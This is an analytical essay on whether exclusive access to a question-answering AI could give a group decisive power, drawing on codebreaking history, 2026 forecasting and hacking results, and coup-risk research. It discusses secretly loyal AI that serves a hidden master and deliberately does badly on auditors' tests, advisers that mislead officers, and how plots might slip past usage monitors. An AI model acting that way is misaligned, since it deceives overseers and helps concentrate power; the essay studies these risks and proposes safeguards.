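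Mathematical answers that nobody has checked this way can still contain mistakes. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

A proof that passes the computer's check is correct even if the AI that wrote it is usually wrong, so its users do not need the long record of success they would want from a forecaster. However, the ability to prove theorems is different from the ability to rule. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis answered one of the most famous questions in mathematics but gave Anthropic no visible power over anyone.

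### Two arguments for a ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams. They argue that much of the error in political forecasts comes from chance and can't be removed, and that skilled people are already close to the limit, whereas human limitations in chess leave a lot of room for a better player.

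The Brier score shows what such a limit would look like. If an event really has an 80% chance, even a forecaster who knows this expects a score of

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

If an event's true chance is *p*, the best possible average score is *p*(1 − *p*). If that limit were close to 0.17 on every question and the best people scored 0.17, an AI could hardly improve on them. But nobody can observe the true chance of a single election, so nobody can tell from the scores alone how close people are to the limit.

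Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that the amount of real chance varies with the question. The result of a sports match may depend heavily on luck. The effect of cheap AI labour on human employment may look like a matter of chance but depend mostly on facts about technology and economics that a sufficiently good forecaster could work out. De Neufville adds that today's AI forecasters have some flaws that look easy to fix, such as failing to read certain web pages, so they probably haven't reached their limit.

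Access to secrets also changes the limit on forecasting, because a codebreaker who reads an enemy's orders has less need to forecast. The tests described above use public information, so they cannot measure what an AI could do with a state's intercepts and satellite images.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a superior mind gains less from its superiority the further ahead it plans. They accept that AI may far surpass people at work that others can evaluate on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software. But long-range plans are like weather forecasts. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but a few weeks ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. A strategy that depends on the reactions of many other people over several years faces the same difficulty.

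They support this with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examination. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, mayors about 0.6, and doctors about 1.2. If raw intelligence helped more with long-range decisions than with other work, they argue, the people who make those decisions should have had the highest scores. This evidence is rather weak. Voters and company boards also choose leaders for their charm, connections and ambition, which the army did not test. Chief executives' scores also rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. And the scores of Swedish conscripts are poor evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

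Beneath the essay, one reader also objected that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that people could not match, so the argument would have to rule out every such strategy. Another pointed out that scientists also pursue programmes that take decades to pay off.

Barak and Edelman argue against the fear that AI itself will take control. They imagine an AI with long-term plans competing against people who have powerful AI advisers of their own, and they expect the advisers to make the contest roughly even. If one group had sole use of such an adviser, its rivals would have none, so the argument gives little reason to think those rivals could compete. It does suggest that the group would gain more from know-how and facts about the near future than from a long-term plan.

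The 2026 results do not settle whether there is a ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched the best forecasters but not clearly passed them. If progress stopped there, it would strongly support their view. The bots gained almost 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but only one more by the summer, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Two more years of results should show whether they are levelling off. Those results would still provide little evidence about Barak and Edelman's argument, because FutureEval's questions usually resolve within a few months.

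The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* offers another hint that forecasters may be near a limit on accuracy. In 2022 the Institute asked superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields about coming events, and on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Groups with quite different skills would likely reach the same accuracy if both were near a limit. But the groups argued with each other during the tournament, and they may have shared the same blind spots.

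### What forecasting skill has earned

Forecasting systems that only match the best human forecasters can be valuable because they are fast and cheap. Alexander asked one whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and put the chance at 7%, in five minutes and for $8. A second system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%. A team of superforecasters might need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A government could ask an AI thousands of such questions every day.

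This speed can make money on prediction markets. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is about 57,000 times the starting amount, or a doubling roughly every two weeks. A skilled person can also find mispriced bets, but each one might take hours to find and study, and a few thousand dollars may be enough to correct its price. An AI can look through hundreds of markets a week.

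Another seven months at the same rate would have made the founder one of the richest people in the world. When Alexander asked whether he expected that, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. The story comes from the founder himself, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it. But his explanation is believable, because the profits came from other bettors' mistakes, and Kalshi had a limited number of them.

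The stock market is much larger. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, told Alexander that it was beating the market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether shares as a whole rose or fell. He acknowledged that this could be luck. An investor who sustained that performance for many years would become extremely rich, although other funds would look for the same opportunities. They could reduce the advantage without discovering its source, as Germany did in the Mediterranean.

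### Claude Mythos Preview and unreleased models

No one had exclusive access to forecasting skill in 2026. The bot that won Metaculus's spring FutureEval tournament used commercial search services and models that anybody could pay for, and the developer of the eleventh-place bot had published its code.

Hacking ability was more exclusive, at least briefly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because it was so much better than earlier models at attacking computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), concluded that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, by about seven months of normal progress, but it was less clear whether it was much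 better at finding them.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for anyone to use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything the selected organisations had. Still, those organisations' largely exclusive access had lasted about two months, and Anthropic's somewhat longer because it had the model first.

The organisations found it harder to act on the model's answers than to get them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. The need for fixes would not have slowed an attacker with the same list, because one unfixed flaw can be enough to break into a system. Exclusive access to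 this kind of knowledge may therefore be worth more to an attacker than to a defender.

Leading laboratories also had models stronger than anything they sold. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from one of these. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that it solved or made progress on 372. This is probably the closest publicly known case to exclusive access to a question-answering AI, because nobody outside the company could use the model. OpenAI then published the results, which brought it attention and made them available to everyone. A company that asked about its competitors' weaknesses would have had less reason to publish the answers.

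### How far behind rivals are

People often describe the lead of one AI over another in months, but the figures measure different things.

| Comparison | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised forecasting systems and general models | About 6 months (Alexander) | Accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions |
| A model with good forecasting software around it and the same model without it | About 9 months (Metaculus) | Scores in forecasting tournaments |
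| Mythos Preview and the previous trend | About 7 months (Epoch AI) | Skill at exploiting software flaws |
| Mythos Preview and a public model of its class | About 2 months | Time between announcements by one company |
| The best closed and open-weight models | Some months | General ability |

Open-weight models are those their developers let anyone download and run. By December 2026 the best were Chinese. *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) shows that between 2023 and 2026 open-weight models repeatedly caught up with closed ones but never took a significant lead on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Votes measure what users like, so an open-weight model could match closed models there and still be well behind at hacking or research.

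The leading AI companies were sometimes very close in ability. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof soon afterwards, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This suggests neither had a large lead in mathematics. Release dates are an imperfect guide, though, because either company could have had its proof for some time and published it only when it expected the other to publish.

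A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer six months ahead has a model that can handle tasks about three times as long (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2), and a two-month lead allows tasks about one and a half times as long. Whether that would change the outcome of a contest depends on whether winning requires the longer tasks.

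Selling access to an AI can shorten its developer's lead, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, which is known as distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A group that wanted to keep its lead could refuse to sell access to its best model. It would lose the revenue, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell how far ahead the group was.

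## What the record implies for exclusive access to a question-answering AI

A group that kept its best model to itself would have much the same problem as the British had with Ultra, because its rivals might learn something each time it used its knowledge. But an AI differs from a broken cipher in ways that affect uptake, source protection and adaptation.

### How an AI differs from a broken cipher

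Unlike a decrypted message, an AI can answer a general's objections as he raises them, and its user can also ask it how to win over a sceptical minister. When Israeli officers read the Hamas plan, an AI with access to the files could also have shown them the 2018 version. This kind of help is most useful when people lack time or information, and less useful with a leader like Stalin, who could reword his question until the answer suited him.

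An AI might also persuade people better than a human adviser. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, recalled an experiment in which an AI argued with people on Reddit and did about as well as the most persuasive human commenters (AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, August 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a newer paper whose title states that AI systems "out-persuade expert humans". But a general may be harder to persuade than a stranger on the internet, who loses nothing by changing an opinion. The general may lose his post if he changes his mind about a war.

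An AI could also help its owners hide their advantage. For each decision, it could estimate how suspicious a success would look and suggest a use that rivals would put down to luck. But the owners could not easily hide that they had an AI, because anyone can see that a company is building data centres and releasing models. Germany, by contrast, believed for years that nobody could read Enigma. Rivals would probably suspect that the AI's owners had a lead without knowing how large it was.

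A cipher break ends when the enemy changes the cipher. An AI that works from satellite pictures, trade figures and past behaviour has no single weakness of that kind, so rivals would have to change what they do or get a comparable AI. Changing what they do can be fairly cheap. Suppose a state can attack one of two targets, worth 10 and 6 to it, and the defender can protect only one. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker always goes for the better target and averages 5. If the defender has an AI that predicts the choice perfectly, the attacker gets nothing. But the attacker can leave the choice to chance, picking the better target three times in eight and the other five times in eight. It then averages 3.75 whichever target the defender protects:

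⅝ × 6 = ⅜ × 10 = 3.75.

No AI can predict a fair dice roll, so perfect prediction reduces this attacker's gains by only a quarter. The reduction would be larger if the AI could also see troops moving after the roll.

The most important difference between Ultra and a question-answering AI is probably know-how. Ultra helped the Allies put their ships and aircraft in the right places, but it could not supply more of them. An AI might design weapons or cheaper factories, and so give its owner new force. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares a country with powerful AI facing a country three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

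The comparison leaves out the work of turning knowledge into weapons. The Marines would win because they had rifles. Swordsmen with a perfect description of a rifle would still need good steel, explosives, machine tools and people trained to use them, which would take years to get. The stolen bomb design saved the Soviet Union only a year or two for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues report a similar objection from sceptics about fast economic growth, who point out that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. An AI could shorten those stages too, for example by designing a plant that needs fewer workers, but somebody would still have to build the plant.

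Amodei, too, imagines AI that does more than answer questions. He describes a "country" of 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million working on drone manufacture and another 10 million on weapons research. An AI that only answered questions would leave most of that work to people.

### A rough estimate

Five quantities give a rough idea of what exclusive access would be worth:

expected successes = cases per year × accuracy gained × uptake × share not given up for secrecy × years of access.

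A *case* is a decision or project that would succeed if the holder knew the right answer. This excludes battles like Crete, where the defenders had foreknowledge but lacked other things they needed. *Accuracy gained* is the increase in the chance of having the right answer, and *uptake* here is the share of those answers that the holder acts on properly. All the inputs below are illustrative guesses, though the history gives some idea of what is reasonable.

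Suppose first that a government uses an AI as the Allies used Ultra, to work out what a rival is doing. Twenty times a year it faces an important decision that depends on this. Its analysts would be right 60% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, a gain of 0.25. The government acts on half of the better answers, and secrecy costs it a fifth of the uses it would otherwise make. It has the AI to itself for one year:

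20 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.

The government therefore gets two important decisions right that it would otherwise have got wrong.

Now suppose it asks the same AI for designs instead. Four projects a year lack nothing but know-how, and the AI raises the chance of a workable design from 10% to 60%. Engineers can test a design before relying on it, so uptake is higher, at 0.8. The government can use most designs openly, so secrecy costs it only a tenth:

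4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.44.

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs we know least about matter most. The table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Range when reading a rival | Successes | Range for know-how | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 5 to 40 | 0.5 to 4 | 0.5 to 10 | 0.2 to 3.6 |
| Accuracy gained | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
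| Uptake | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| Share not given up for secrecy | 0.5 to 1 | 1.3 to 2.5 | 0.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Years of access | 1/6 to 5 | 0.3 to 10 | 1/6 to 5 | 0.2 to 7.2 |

The length of exclusive access changes the result most, by a factor of 30 both for reading a rival and for know-how. The range runs from two months, like the early access to Mythos, to five years, like the longest-lived wartime source. Five years may seem far too long for an AI, but if the maximum were two years, duration would still matter most for reading a rival. For know-how, the number of suitable projects would then matter more, and nobody knows how many things a government could build if it knew how. Accuracy gets most of the attention in tests of AI, but here it changes the result only fourfold because it can't exceed 100%.

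The formula treats every year alike, but one success can lead to others, which makes the duration of access matter even more. If successful designs let the government take on 50% more projects each year, five years of access would produce about 19 working designs instead of 7.

Designs also take time to build, perhaps much longer than the AI stays exclusive. The holder can still keep its lead, because rivals who get the same answer a year later and build at the same speed will have the weapon a year later. But they may need less time, because they will have seen that it works.

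Most corrected decisions would reduce losses or speed up a win, as most decrypts did, so the number of successes doesn't measure power. If one corrected decision in a hundred changed who won a major contest, two would give the government about a 2% chance of such a change in a year. If one working design in twenty did so, 1.44 designs would give it about a 7% chance. The one-in-a-hundred and one-in-twenty odds are the weakest guesses in the estimate. The record contains very few designs that changed the balance between strong states, and one working design for the right thing could be worth more than hundreds of good decisions.

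### Sources that nobody exposed

The estimate depends most on how long a secret source lasts, which is where the historical record is least reliable. The record can include only sources that somebody later revealed. Suppose that half of all secret sources last two years and half last twenty, and that historians have learned of 80% of the short-lived ones but only 20% of the long-lived ones. The known sources would last 5.6 years on average, while the true average would be 11.

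The record is also biased in the other direction, because agencies like to publicise their triumphs and historians seldom write books about a source that produced nothing useful. It therefore probably understates how long sources last and overstates what a typical one achieved. These errors partly cancel out in the estimate, but there is no way to tell by how much.

More worryingly, some ruler may have owed their position to a source that nobody knows about. A group that took over a country this way would have had good reason to hide the source, and would have controlled the archives. The takeover itself would be hard to miss, and historians can usually explain takeovers by pointing to armies, money and allies. But the standard histories of the Second World War also seemed complete before Ultra became public. The possibility of hidden cases is a reason to be less confident that secret knowledge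 has never brought lasting rule, though not positive evidence that it has.

The gap is even wider for AI. Few people need to know what a leader asks a machine, so a private AI adviser could leave fewer witnesses than a codebreaking centre does.

### Exclusive access and loyal machines

Most of the recent work on AI and the seizure of power concerns systems that do more than answer questions. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Exclusive access to such abilities is one of their three risk factors. Another is singular loyalty, where AI systems that do the work of soldiers, officials or engineers obey one person or a small group. The third is secret loyalty, where systems appear to serve an institution but really serve somebody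 else.

Many earlier plotters, such as those in Moscow in August 1991, failed because they could not count on their own troops. Loyal machines would remove that obstacle. They would not have to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Each risk factor can make the others worse. A head of state with sole use of an excellent adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems adopted and whether they were loyal enough to rely on. If an AI company's AI engineers obeyed only its head, he could have them build secret loyalties into later systems, including some that the armed forces might buy. Secretly loyal systems could also restore exclusive access where everybody officially had the same AI, by helping their master fully and doing poor work for everyone else.

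In the AXRP interview, Davidson separated these factors more sharply. He thought a head of state could seize power with loyal military AI alone, without brilliant strategic advice, because the strategy would be obvious. He found it "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thought a plotter would most naturally use it to get loyal systems into important institutions. Otherwise the plotter would need something closer to science fiction, such as automated factories that quickly produced very powerful weapons.

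This fits the failures of Beria and Kryuchkov, who still depended on other people's obedience. On Davidson's account, better advice is dangerous mainly because it could help someone end that dependence.

He also expected AI to master strategic planning later than coding or mathematics, because it is harder to train. A computer can check a proof at once, but a political plan may take years to produce results, and those results may depend on many other things. If he is right, an AI that could design weapons might arrive before one equally good at politics, and its owner would have to manage the politics without much help from it.

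Companies and heads of state would start with different advantages. A company has exclusive access to its own models by default, but it would have to hide any loyalty it built into systems for the government. Researchers with a better test might find that loyalty years later. A president could argue openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, but would have to intervene a good deal in AI development to get exclusive access.

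Fear of the AI might deter some plotters. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that anyone able to give an AI a secret loyalty should worry that it has secret goals of its own. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to the AI. Davidson was unconvinced because a company already selling its AI everywhere would have accepted most of that risk. Filan's point is probably stronger for armed machines than for an adviser, whose owner can at least think about an answer before acting on it.

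### Dominating other countries

A group that took over one country would still be far from ruling the world. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could neutralise those weapons too, for instance by finding every submarine or stopping every missile, leaving other states defenceless. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

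Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm other states as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison again leaves out the epidemics and local allies that helped the Spaniards.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes an AI that serves as a "virtual Bismarck", advising a country, a group or one person on strategy. The comparison also illustrates the limits of advice, though Amodei may not have intended that. Bismarck had the Prussian army to back his plans, and he sometimes had to threaten to resign before his king would follow his advice.

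Amodei doubts that anyone could defend against such an AI without a comparable one. He also fears that the leader would be hard to catch, because each generation of AI can help design the next. This matters because the estimate is most sensitive to how long the lead lasts. If a six-month lead grew to ten years, most of the historical comparisons would stop being useful. Amodei has an interest in the conclusion, since he runs a company that competes for that lead and he wants democracies to have it. He also worries about AI companies, but ranks them below governments because companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

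His critics question almost every step. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Others they cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts into three groups in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. One group expects the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power. Another expects people to lose control of the AI. The third expects AI to take over much human work without producing any technology that lets one side prevail over all others.

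The evidence needed to settle part of this disagreement doesn't exist yet. The leads of 2026 lasted months, which fits the view that espionage and competition erode them. But a self-reinforcing lead might look much the same until it began to grow. Fearon's argument depends on what is physically possible. However clever an AI is, it cannot find a submarine that leaves no detectable trace, though it might discover a trace that nobody has thought to look for.

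Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage any project that comes close to a strategic monopoly, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres, and think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because cyberattacks might not work and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. An AI that only answers questions would look about as harmless as any AI could. Rivals could see its data centres, but they could not easily tell whether its owner was asking about cancer or submarines.

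### When advice alone would be enough

The scenarios differ in who, or what, has to carry out the plan.

| Scenario | Who or what acts | Would advice be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers plan a coup with better advice | Soldiers who join or stand aside | Yes, if enough people cooperate |
| An elected leader removes checks on their power | Officials, party members and judges | Yes, if enough of them go along |
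| A state wins a war through better decisions | Its existing forces | Yes, if the sides are nearly equal |
| A state develops a decisive weapon | Engineers and factories | Yes, given materials and time |
| An AI misleads people who rely on it | Those people | Yes, but they must be using it |
| Machines replace soldiers and obey one person | The machines | No |
| A company secretly builds an army of robots | The robots | No |

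Where advice would be enough, the historical limits still apply, because people have to carry it out. The most serious of these cases may be an elected leader who gradually removes checks on their power. Such a leader already has supporters, legal authority and officials who are used to obeying, and each step may be small enough that nobody has to take an obvious risk. Like a government that learns of a plot early, this leader would need advice only to use their existing power better.

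Misleading advice works differently from secret knowledge, because the AI's owner gains from other people's mistakes. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people may come to depend on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that made them. Forethought describes a more sudden version, in which most officers use the same adviser and it tells them all that a coup already has broad support. If Naunihal Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, a false report like this could persuade them to join the coup, which secret knowledge could not do. But it would require an AI that many people used and trusted, which is nearly the opposite of exclusive access. Some officers would presumably also check the report by calling each other.

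80,000 Hours also discusses what it calls overwhelming cognitive advantage, where a group is so far ahead that it could persuade others to give up power or quickly build a secret military force. It describes this as closer to science fiction. Persuasion on that scale would need only advice and people to deliver it, but there may be a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be, and people with power usually try hard to keep it.

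An AI that only answers questions could also easily lead to one that acts, since, as Bostrom noted, an oracle could write the code for it. The owner would then need computers to run the new AI and, for physical tasks, machines for it to control. This would add little to the military force of a country with few robots, but it could add a great deal if the country had already automated much of its army and industry. The danger of exclusive access may therefore depend more on how many machines are ready to carry out the answers than on the AI that gives them.

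### Safeguards and their costs

The estimate depends most on how long access stays exclusive, so the most direct safeguard is to keep that period short. In the treasure game, the informed player's advantage disappeared once the other player had the same information. Forethought recommends sharing strategic ability widely. Where that would be dangerous, it recommends that the company at least share it with its own employees and board, auditors, all political parties and some foreign governments. Amodei proposes a narrower version for individuals, in which anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have an AI at least as capable as the one the government is using against them.

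Sharing access adds people who might leak the model's answers or sell them to a foreign state. Forethought would not share weapons design widely, and would at first give hacking ability only to those who protect critical systems. Equal access also does not make people equally able to act, as the trial with Kenyan business owners suggested. Members of a legislature might have the same AI as the president but have fewer staff to question it and no soldiers to command.

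Limiting exclusive access can conflict with other safety rules. Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block the release of dangerous ones. Blocking a release protects the public from misuse, but the company still has the model. A rule meant to stop terrorists from using an AI could therefore prolong its developer's exclusive access, unless it also required the company to stop using the model or to let others supervise its use. Amodei's proposed tests cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, so an AI whose only exceptional skill was political strategy might pass them all.

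A second safeguard is to make developers disclose what their unreleased models can do, so that others can take precautions, such as refusing to rely on a single supplier or asking harder questions about a company's sudden success. When Forethought published its report, no rule required companies to disclose this publicly. California, New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Amodei says such laws aim to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents.

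However, disclosure also tells competitors what is possible, which has often been the most valuable part of a secret. It could frighten a rival state into sabotage, or make other countries unwilling to negotiate with a country that knows so much more than they do. Forethought suggests giving the most sensitive details only to legislators, regulators and auditors. Even they could not be sure of the truth, since a secretly loyal model might deliberately do badly on their tests. 80,000 Hours adds that publicity about power grabs could inspire ambitious people to attempt one, or lead each side to try to seize power before the others do.

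A third safeguard is to limit unmonitored use. Forethought recommends that companies log how their staff use internal models, review the logs for suspicious patterns, and require several people to approve access to versions without safety restrictions. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let any individual use large amounts of computing power without accountability. These measures could work even while access stays exclusive, because other people could see what someone asked the AI to help with.

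Monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose the staff of a company have a million conversations a year with its best model, and ten of them are part of a plot. A monitor that catches 90% of these, and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand, would raise about 1,009 alarms, of which only nine would be real. A small team could still check them all, since that is about three a day. A harder problem is that each question in a plot may look innocent on its own, and much of what an ambitious politician would ask about, such as lobbying or election law, is legal.

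A log of everything a president had asked an AI would reveal plans, fears and weaknesses, and whoever kept it might acquire some of Hoover's influence. Dividing the logs among several reviewers would reduce that danger but make leaks more likely. Review also slows people down, which a government in a crisis would resent.

Some measures that restrain one group would strengthen another. 80,000 Hours says that closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power but may make it easier for officials. Merging the companies into one national project could improve security and reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would leave nobody outside the project able to check its work. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

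The people most able to misuse an AI are also the most able to exempt themselves from these rules. A chief executive could demand private access by citing productivity, and a head of state by citing national security. Forethought accepts that a determined leader might remove many safeguards, but argues that most people who seize power do so because an opportunity appears. This is plausible but hard to test, because people who never had the opportunity leave no record. If it is right, even rules that a leader could eventually overturn would help, because doing so would take time and other people would see it happening.
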